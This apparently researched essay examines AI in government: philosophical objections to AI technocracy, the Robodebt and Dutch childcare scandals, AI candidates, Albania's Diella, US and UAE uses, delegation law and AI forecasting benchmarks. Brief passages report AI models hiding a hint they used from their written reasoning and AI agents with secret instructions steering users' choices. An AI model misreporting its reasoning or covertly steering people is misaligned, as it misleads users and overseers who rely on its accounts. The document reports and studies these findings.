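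The next objection is that people will not consider a government legitimate unless they participate in it. Sætra answers that everyone would be equally excluded from making policy and equally free to debate values, and that citizens could help to design the algorithms. But he words the objection as a claim about what people will accept, which makes it easier to answer than it should be. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. A usurper, for example, can be popular without being legitimate. Defenders of an AI technocracy would still have to show that it had a right to rule, and neither popularity nor perfect decisions would show that.

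Another objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. Sætra points out that this would ban even a car's brake-assist system, and adds that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be corrupt either. The brake example defeats the objection as a blanket rule, but someone can accept brake assist and still insist that a human decide whether to send a person to prison. If the reason is that a person should take responsibility for the sentence, this narrower objection applies even to a perfect system.

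The fourth objection is that nobody can control a system that nobody understands. Sætra replies that politicians do not understand their economists' calculations either, and that people can judge a machine by its results. He also says that AI is transparent as long as nobody hides anything, but by that standard a system could be transparent to people who cannot understand it. Danaher had already argued that faults in present governments are no reason to accept worse ones. Sætra answers that he only needs to show that AI would be an improvement overall.

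Judging the box by its results has limits, however. If it has made 300 decisions without a serious error, people can be about 95 per cent confident that its serious error rate on similar decisions is below 1 per cent. A country that gave it 1,000 such decisions a year could still suffer almost ten serious errors. People can also learn little from the record about decisions unlike those 300. A perfect system would avoid these problems, since it would make no errors and anyone could follow its reasoning.

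The last objection is that nobody can be held accountable for a machine's decisions. Sætra suggests holding its makers legally responsible or creating a human council to oversee it. He concedes that few people could do the overseeing, and that putting AI in power partly means putting its makers in power, most of whom want profits. A council that cannot follow the machine's reasoning can act only after something has visibly gone wrong. If the system were fully explainable, the council could oversee it properly, and only those who chose the goals would be to blame for a bad result.

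Sætra concludes that the objections do not defeat an AI technocracy if people choose its values democratically, monitor it for bias and other faults, and keep a backup. He notes that many programs trained on normal behaviour ran into trouble when people's behaviour changed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The backup would have to include people who still know how to govern. If 5 per cent of the remaining experienced officials retire each year and nobody replaces them, about a fifth are left after 30 years.

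He calls the defence shallow because its three premises don't settle the question until someone has answered the objections, and because he leaves out several objections, including discrimination and loss of freedom. He also ends up defending a fairly modest kind of technocracy, closer to an independent central bank than to rule by Plato's philosophers.

He has since become more cautious. In 2022, with Harald Borgebund and Mark Coeckelbergh, he criticised AI researchers for using the word "democracy" too loosely, and he later wrote *How to Save Democracy from AI*. Some months after President Trump's second inauguration, he gave an interview to Pondering AI, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*. He argues there, much as Habermas did, that people revise their goals while they argue about policy, and that they also learn what their neighbours want by arguing. This counts against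 his own 2020 plan, in which people debate values and leave policy to the machine.

One of his examples is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind program that drafts statements for a group to agree on. In DeepMind's study, people preferred its drafts to those of human mediators. But he says on Pondering AI that the group can reach agreement without its members talking to each other. He still thinks every democracy contains some technocracy, but he warns against trying to "go all out".

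### What each kind of automation would lose

The box relies on people to state their goals. Lechterman compares several machines that would work out what people want without being told, and one that would not need to work it out.

The smallest change is to let a machine stand for election. In 2018 a chatbot called Alisa was put forward against Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand built one called SAM that was also intended for political office. Voters could still remove such a politician, but Lechterman thinks it would lack a human representative's powers of persuasion and judgement, at least for the foreseeable future.

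The physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a personal bot, which they would train by answering questions and sharing data. The bots would then negotiate laws with one another. The bots could represent far more of what people think than one vote every few years does. But Lechterman argues that the country might lose the expertise of professional politicians, and that the system would favour citizens with the education, time and interest to train their bots well.

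The writer Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" in which the government might infer what people want from their travel, purchases and searches, without asking them any questions. Lechterman objects that behaviour is a poor guide to what people value. A smoker buys cigarettes every day, but she may vote to tax them because she wants to give up. Other wishes are cruel or ignorant, and people sometimes drop them after hearing the other side. A perfect system could distinguish the smoker's habit from her wish to give up, but to account for a debate that never took place, it would also have to predict how the debate would have changed everyone's mind.

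Lechterman's most radical machine, the algocrat, would read everything in digital form and rule by its own judgement of justice and the common good, considering people's preferences only when it thought they mattered. He uses it to test the standard defences of democracy. The defence based on good results fails at once. He doubts that the defence based on social equality does much better, because a machine doesn't enjoy privileges as a neighbour might, and being ruled by it might not make anyone socially inferior to anyone else.

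That holds only if no human controls the machine. The engineers who maintain it, and anyone who can switch it off, would have a power that everyone else lacks. Sætra's box avoids this problem only because nobody made it.

The defence of democracy that does survive is that people want to see the laws they live under as their own work. Lechterman reports the view that even perfectly governed citizens would feel alienated from their country without this, but he suspects that many would accept that alienation in return for much less injustice. A single vote has little influence in a democracy, but a citizen can also join a party or start a campaign. Under the algocrat, the machine would determine how much influence those efforts had.

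### Reasons that a citizen can check

In 2022 the political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari raised an objection that applies to everyday administration as well as to hypothetical AI rulers. They focus on officials and courts that apply laws parliament has already passed. Starting from Christiano's argument that people must be able to see that the state is treating them as equals, they set two conditions for what they call publicity. An official decision must rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and the person affected must have access to those reasons.

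Suppose a law offers retraining to anyone who needs it to find work. A program refuses a woman's application because 70 per cent of people with a similar age, address and job history found work without it. Even if that figure is correct, it describes other people and does not show whether she would be among the 30 per cent who did not. If she cannot find out what the program compared, she cannot point out what it missed, such as an injury that prevents her from doing her old job.

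A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes, but it would not answer this objection. Explaining the calculation is not enough either. "People on your street seldom need retraining" is a clear explanation, but a person's street is not a criterion in the law.

The theorists accept that human officials can also hide their motives, so a fair comparison has to look at how the office worked before it used the program. They want institutions that guarantee reasons for decisions, for example by having a caseworker make the final decision. This helps only if the reasons in her letter are the ones that settled the case, which they are not if she reads the program's answer first and then writes a justification for it.

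The publicity objection does not apply to a perfect system whose explanations cite the law and the applicant's own circumstances. Such a system might treat her better than many officials do. But according to a notice from MINT Lab, his research group, titled *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to challenge governing power as well as know about it. Although no appeal against a perfect system would succeed, people would need appeals to find out that it was perfect and to notice if it stopped being so.

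### Rulers who no longer need to ask

The philosopher Mathias Risse considers the balance of power between governments and citizens rather than single decisions. He points out that democracy has always depended on equipment. The Athenians used a slotted stone slab to choose officials by lot and a water clock to time speeches. He compares AI to roads, which can connect a poor district to jobs or cut it off, depending on where planners put them. Nuclear power, by contrast, needs a strong elite to run it wherever it is built.

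Risse draws on the political scientist David Stasavage, who argues that early rulers shared power with councils partly because they lacked information. A king who doesn't know how much grain a valley grows has to ask the farmers, who can demand something in return. Once his officials have maps and land surveys, he can tax the valley without asking. With AI, a government could find out, on a far larger scale, what people earn, want and plan. A perfect system makes this objection stronger, because the more the government learns from it, the less it needs from its citizens. But Stasavage thinks technology is less likely to undermine well-established democracies than countries where autocracy is a realistic alternative.

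Risse also describes a democratic utopia in which AI informs voters, introduces them to people who disagree with them, consults them on many issues, replaces judges, and calls an election when confidence in the government falls too low. He warns against letting this vision guide policy, because it assumes that many issues have a single most intelligent solution and because building it would create enormous state powers that someone could hijack. Making the system reliable would not prevent this, since a system that reliably serves whoever sets its goals would also serve a usurper. He prefers tools that help people argue and decide for themselves, such as vTaiwan, an online process in which Taiwanese citizens, officials and companies worked out how to deal with businesses such as Uber.

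### Someone has to set the values

The AI Economist shows why a government cannot get its goals from better calculation. Its designers chose its goal, which was to maximise the economy's production multiplied by a measure of equality that ranges from 0 to 1.

| Taxes | Production | Equality | Production × equality | Production × equality² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| Medium | 90 | 0.6 | 54 | 32.4 |
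| High | 60 | 0.8 | 48 | 38.4 |

Medium taxes score highest under the designers' formula. Someone who squares equality to give it more weight will pick high taxes, and someone who cares only about production will pick low ones. A better simulation could correct the figures for production and equality, but it could not show which formula is right.

A machine could learn the formula from the public. Sætra's favourite example is WeBuildAI, a project in which people involved with a food charity helped to build the program that distributed its donations. Each participant trained a model of their priorities, and the program counted each model's ranking as a vote on where to send the food. But somebody had to choose how to count the votes. Suppose three models rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Under simple majority rule, A wins by three votes to two. WeBuildAI used a method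 that also gives credit for lower places. If first place earns two points and second place earns one, B wins by seven points to six.

The algocrat is a more ambitious answer, because it would work out for itself what is just. If moral questions have true answers and the machine can find them, nobody needs to choose its values. But its makers would still have to teach it what counts as a good moral argument, and a citizen who disagreed with it would struggle to tell which of them was mistaken. The objection would fail only against a system that was perfect at choosing goals as well as pursuing them, and even then Estlund's question of what makes the machine boss would remain.

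People also change their values. A perfect system built on the values of most British voters in 1950 would have convicted men of homosexual acts without error and explained each verdict clearly. In 1967, after years of campaigning, Parliament legalised sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales. The system would have detected this change of opinion only if someone had set it up to keep surveying people's values.

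## Public tasks given to AI systems, 2018 to 2026

Governments were handing real decisions to programs much cruder than the almost perfect governing machines that philosophers were discussing at the time. Two of these programs, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, caused national scandals, and official inquiries later worked out what had gone wrong.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair

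In 2016 Australia's welfare department began using an automated system, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually covered a whole year. So the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings people had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The program spread her A$26,000 over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and counted A$13,000 as unreported earnings from her time on benefits.

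Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year. The new system sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week, and the recipients had to find payslips that might be several years old. If they did not reply, the department could treat the average as their real income, and the debt took effect. Nobody else was likely to object, and the benefit claimants often had no idea where the figure came from.

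In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, nearly A$2,000 each. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper basis in law. The arithmetic was correct, but officials had chosen an unlawful method and cut back the human checks that might have caught its absurd results.

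From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give each claim for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials examined the claims with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International reported that the officials who examined a claim did not know why it had scored highly.

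The worst harm came from how officials then treated parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs. For years the tax authority held that these parents had no right to any benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and should have paid €2,000 herself, but had receipts for only €1,900, could have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. A parliamentary committee described the result as "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

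Human review of each case would have prevented many of the Australian debts, because an official with the woman's payslips could have seen the mistake. Officials did review the Dutch parents' cases, but this helped them much less. Even a perfect risk model would have sent parents with small gaps in their paperwork to officials who demanded full repayment.

### Candidates who promised to obey a machine

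Neither country's voters had chosen to put a program in charge of benefits, but a few candidates have asked voters to give AI a role in government. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda stood for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising that AI would analyse residents' petitions and help set fair budgets. He received 4,013 votes, about 9 per cent, and came last of three.

In Britain's July 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to a chatbot version of him, and volunteers would score the policy ideas from these conversations. He promised to vote in Parliament according to their scores. He received 179 votes, or 0.3 per cent. The next month Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to carry out the decisions of a chatbot called VIC, and received 327 votes out of about 11,000.

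These results are weak evidence of what people think of AI, since unknown candidates usually do badly. The candidate in each election was legally a human, and no court would have made him keep his promise to obey the software, so he could always have overruled it. OpenAI shut down Miller's access to the chatbot during the campaign for breaking its rules, and it could have done the same if he had become mayor.

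Takahiro Anno, a Japanese engineer, gave AI a smaller role and did much better. He used it to collect and sort voters' suggestions for his manifesto but made the decisions himself. He won about 150,000 votes in the 2024 Tokyo governor's election and a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in 2025.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, the best-known AI office-holder, got its position without an election. It began in 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's website. In September of that year the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence and said it would help to make public tenders completely free of corruption.

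A year later there was little sign of this. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own. Reida Kashta, the head of the public procurement agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister says the target for bringing AI into procurement is autumn of the following year.

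Diella's legal status is also unclear. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible to sit in parliament to become ministers. The president's decree of September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, but according to ABC Color the government never named anyone as legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for them.

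In November 2026 Rama presented a new model for central purchasing and announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This plan is more modest than the one he announced in 2025, and better, because a firm that can inspect the file does not have to trust the software. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes procurement as a new task for Diella and gives the government's figures for its existing work on the website, 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. None of this reporting shows Diella awarding a contract.

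Prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They allege that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group, and a court placed its director under house arrest. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, notes that no one had been convicted by September 2026 and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

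The case still points to a weakness in the plan, because people who take bribes can rig a tender without bribing the program if they write its instructions. For example, an official could require bidders to have completed three similar projects in the past five years, knowing that only his friend's company has done so. An incorruptible program would then choose the friend's company every time.

### Advice in the Emirates and drafts in Washington

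The United Arab Emirates has announced more than Albania and has described more carefully who makes the decisions. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write laws. The planned system would link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of each law, and suggest amendments. The government expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies.

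An advisory member has no vote, and a federal law still needs the approval of the cabinet and the country's rulers, so the Emirates have formally delegated only advice. But faster drafting can make that approval less meaningful by leaving ministers less time to read each law. If ministers have 100 hours a month to read draft laws, and a 70 per cent cut in drafting time raises the number they receive from ten to 33, the time they can spend on each falls from ten hours to about three. The government has published little about what the system advises or how often ministers reject its advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the cabinet is consulting it or deferring to it. Most residents didn't have much control over the laws before the system was introduced either, since nobody elects the rulers.

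American officials have used AI mainly to get rid of rules and to write new ones faster. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* published details of a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led until May. The presentation described an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that would review about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that no law required. The office expected to eliminate about half of the 200,000 by January 2026. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool to decide on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. Housing staff confirmed that they had used AI in this way, but one said it had repeatedly misread the law. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. Most of the regulations were still in force at the end of January 2026.

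ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." That standard may be acceptable for a rule on the format of a form, but the department also regulates aircraft and gas pipelines.

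The evidence of mistakes is clearer in a related use of AI, choosing which contracts to cancel. In 2025 a member of Musk's office wrote a program to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the program gave an AI model only the first few pages of each contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The department said its staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything, and ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the flagged contracts had ended.

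In all these American cases, an official had to sign the final decision. Before an agency adopts or repeals a rule, the law usually also requires it to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give its reasons, which a court can review.

### Lessons from administrative law

Those requirements exist because Congress faced an earlier version of the same problem when it gave power to agencies that knew more than it did and might not share its aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, asks what people who want AI systems to help regulate other AI systems can learn from that experience. His question is narrower than whether AI should run a country, but most of his answers apply to public decisions in general.

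When Congress delegates power to an agency, American law requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. On questions of great importance, Congress must also state clearly that it is delegating the decision. Caputo thinks delegation to AI may need similar limits. For example, people might have to design the rules for autonomous weapons themselves, or at least supervise the design closely.

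Procedure can also make up for some of a supervisor's ignorance. A judge who knows no chemistry can still check whether an agency considered all the evidence on a pesticide, answered its critics and gave the real reasons for its decision. Public comments add facts that the agency lacks, like the Hayek shipper's knowledge of which steamer would leave half empty. They could have helped in Australia, where a fruit picker could have pointed out that people do not earn the same amount every fortnight.

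One of Caputo's examples is setting the level of risk at which an AI company must carry out a full safety evaluation of its system. People would state the principle, an AI would work through the evidence and propose a threshold, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. Another example is deciding where to send the teams that look for dangerous behaviour in a company's AI. The AI could make small changes by itself but would have to explain them, and a person would have to approve any very large one. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and does not offer exact rules.

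The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to transfer. If transport officials decide to scrap a rule and then ask Gemini for a justification, they may get a well-written one that had nothing to do with their decision. An AI system's account of its own reasoning can be unreliable too. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. For now, a well-argued explanation is weak evidence that the procedure worked. Caputo hopes that methods for examining the inside of AI systems will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. If he is right, a court could review an AI's decision more thoroughly than it reviews an agency's today.

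### The non-delegable core

Caputo's approach allows more delegation as the checks improve. Zeynep Engin, a researcher on digital government, and the statistician David Hand argue that some decisions should stay with people however good the machine becomes. They introduced this "non-delegable core" in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument in more detail.

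The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or call for moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Examples are whether to grant bail and whether to take a child into care. Here, Engin and colleagues require a person who takes part in making the decision and is accountable for it. Designing the system beforehand or reviewing its output afterwards is not enough.

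They argue that a machine cannot bear responsibility, whether or not it could equal human judgement. An AI system can keep records and explain its decisions, and a government can switch it off, but citizens who have suffered an injustice have nobody to blame when the chain of authority ends in a machine. This objection is harder to meet than the publicity objection, which a system could answer by giving reasons that citizens could check.

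They also describe an "accountability-capability paradox". As a system improves, the person checking it has less reason to disagree with it and eventually stops looking for errors. If a program is wrong in one case out of five, an official who reads 20 cases a day will find about four mistakes a day and stay alert. If it is wrong in one case out of 1,000, she will find about one every ten weeks, and by then she may be signing everything. Most people still benefit from the greater accuracy, but the official's signature no longer protects those whose cases the program gets wrong.

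One objection is that people can write the rules and let the machine apply them, so that its decisions are still human ones. Engin and colleagues answer that decisions belong in the core because they raise situations the rules did not foresee. Another suggestion is to have one AI check another, but they reply that this lengthens the chain of oversight without putting a person at the end of it. The objection they take most seriously is that a good program can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these advantages are real and improve decisions, but say that they still leave no one to answer for those decisions.

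The weak point in Engin and colleagues' argument is their account of how people answer for decisions now. They describe a traditional system in which a minister is responsible for everything done under her authority, including thousands of decisions she never sees. If she can answer for an official she has never met, it isn't obvious why she cannot answer for a program she approved. Engin and colleagues could say that the official is responsible too, so someone who knew the facts of the case can be questioned. That difference is real, but Robodebt and the Dutch affair suggest it may not matter much in practice. Officials made the Dutch decisions, and it still took a parliamentary inquiry to establish what had happened.

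Having a person answer for each decision, as Engin and colleagues want, can also lead to more wrong decisions, and they do not estimate how many. Suppose courts make 10,000 bail decisions a year. A program would get 3 per cent of them wrong, while judges who see its advice get 4 per cent wrong because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. Keeping the judges would then mean 100 more wrong decisions a year. Someone may accept that so that a person answers for each decision, but would probably not accept 1,000. Engin and colleagues do say that refusing to use a system that would improve results also fails the public, so they would want the judge to see the program's advice.

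They extend the idea to patterns that can't be seen in any single decision. A social media company may have a defensible reason for removing each post and still, over millions of posts, silence one side of a debate. No person could decide every case, so they ask for an institution that constantly watches the overall pattern and has the power to correct it. The Dutch risk model needed this kind of supervision, because a parent with one rejected claim could not have seen that the model treated foreigners differently.

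Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if that person only signs off on what the AI recommends. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning people to oversight only if they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. But a government that wants its officials to make real decisions would do well to test them in a similar way, by occasionally giving them a wrong recommendation in a practice case and seeing who notices.

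### What people say they would accept

In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people how they felt about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI that would have access to their data, and 51 per cent of Europeans were in favour. The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, or about 250 in each, so the national figures could easily be off by six percentage points. The question left out who would set the AI's goals and whether voters could remove it. In 2019, the same university had asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and only about 25 per cent were in favour. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the difference in wording probably explains part of the gap, because giving an AI some seats would leave most of them to people.

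In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 Germans to judge different ways of setting the European Union's budget. Respondents tended to see the process as illegitimate when an algorithm decided alone. When politicians and an algorithm decided together, respondents rated the process and its results about as highly as under the existing system, in which politicians decide alone, but they thought the existing system gave citizens more say.

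Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a different use of AI with 181 people recruited online. An AI interviewer asked some of them about their lives and their views on subjects such as the minimum wage. Some participants could then explore a chart of other people's positions and listen to recordings of the experiences behind them. Everyone saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the chart considered the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more. The experiment shows that presenting other people's views and experiences well can make people more accepting of a decision they dislike, and a government could use the same method to win acceptance for a bad decision. It does not show that people would accept rule by AI, because the AI only collected and displayed opinions.

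Newer surveys find a good deal of caution. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI systems and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation. Americans are especially reluctant to let AI decide alone. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, in which 72 per cent had used a major AI tool. Fewer than 10 per cent would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would accept it as an assistant, including 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole. (The sample came from an online panel, which the researchers weighted to match the population.)

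In September 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked Americans how important it was for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The question did not ask them to give up anything for it, such as accuracy or lower taxes, and people readily call a goal important when it requires no sacrifice. But an earlier poll suggests that many would accept some sacrifice. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whom people would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one per cent chose AI and a human together, 14 per cent a human alone, and 3 per cent AI alone.

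These results are more compatible than they appear in the headlines. The European majority of 2021 answered before ChatGPT existed, and Americans were less keen even then. If the 40 per cent of Americans who favoured the idea and the 80 per cent who now want human control were from the same population, at least 20 per cent of people would hold both opinions. They could do so consistently, because an AI with some seats in a parliament is still under human control if the parliament can expel it, much as a central bank is under parliament's control if parliament can change its mandate.

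Distrust of politicians can also support both answers. In the Associated Press poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party to handle AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found similar doubts across ages and education levels. A voter who distrusts politicians may like the idea of giving some of their seats to an AI system, but she has just as much reason to worry about which politicians will write its instructions.

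## Whether AI systems judge better than people, 2022 to 2026

A voter who would give seats in parliament to an AI system presumably expects it to decide better than the politicians it replaces. Governing takes several abilities, and a system may be excellent at one and poor at another. Of these, researchers have measured forecasting most thoroughly, because anyone can check a forecast once the outcome is known.

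### Forecasting

Many of the recent contests between people and AI systems take place on Metaculus, a website for forecasting public events. According to its *Scores FAQ*, scores depend on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80 per cent while another says 90. The second forecaster scores about 12 points more than the first if it happens (100 × ln(90/80)) and 69 points less if it doesn't (100 × ln(20/10)). Over many such questions, the second averages 4.4 points less per question, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe.

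In 2023 a language model without access to the news did little better than chance at forecasting, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). By 2024 the best models were about as good as the general public. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute that scores forecasts by squared error, so lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model 0.122 if it could see a crowd's forecast and 0.136 if it couldn't.

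Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the programs' average score against the forecasters, where zero would be a draw.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
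| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A team would score about −20 if it gave a probability of 65 per cent to each event that happened and its rivals gave 80 per cent. A team that gave 79.8 per cent would score −0.26. In both 2026 seasons the gap was small enough to be due to chance, so either team may have been better. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

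On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning AI.

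The Cup partly rewards diligence, since entrants earn points for being right early and get nothing for questions they skip. A program can revisit every question every day, which most people don't have time to do. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's own bot came 37th out of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, but it also came 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

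In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human results age. The institute planned a new round for the autumn.

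Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. The benchmark shows forecasters the current price on a betting market, which is already a good forecast, and an earlier model's answers had followed that price almost exactly. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were shown. But the two that came closest were an AI system and the superforecasters' median, so the result casts as much doubt on the humans' skill as on the AI's. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from its bots, so its comparison is stronger evidence.

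The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting events that are settled within a few months. They are also far cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a government could afford a forecast for every road scheme, which it could never do with superforecasters. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that Mantic, a British AI forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

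AI systems seem weaker at predicting what each possible policy would do, which is what a minister most needs to know. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on "if this, then what?" questions in about 2025, they did much worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the institute thought in 2026 that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions.

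Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead. Suppose that the election winner has no effect on the economy, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of a slump before the election. If there is a slump, the opposition has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the economy has a 70 per cent chance of still being bad a year later. Without a slump, these chances are 20 and 10 per cent. The correct forecast is then that the economy has a 58 per cent chance of being bad if the opposition wins and a 22 per cent chance if the government wins. A voter who took this forecast as advice would blame the opposition for the effects of a slump that had helped it win.

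The institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI systems can separate cause from coincidence. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which no government can do. Success in the game would be encouraging, but it would not show that the same system could predict the effects of a real tax.

### Settling disagreements

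In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published an experiment called Democratic AI. Several thousand people took part online in groups of four. Each player received coins and could keep them or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among the players. The researchers trained an AI system to find a rule that would win the votes of simulated players. Real players then tried the AI's rule and one designed by people, and voted between them.

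If one player starts with 10 coins and puts in 2, while the other three start with 2 each and put in everything, the fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. A rule that pays players by the number of coins they put in gives everyone 3.2. A rule that pays them by the share of their own coins they put in gives the rich player 0.8 and the others 4 each. The AI's rule was close to the second, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of what they had. The AI's rule won a majority against the rival rules.

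Winning this vote is weak evidence of good judgement about fairness, because the poorer players could outvote the rich one. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that the method could let a majority exploit a minority, and said they were not proposing government by AI. In a study of a related game, published in 2025, they examined what their AI system did and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players. The players preferred this rule to the AI's own.

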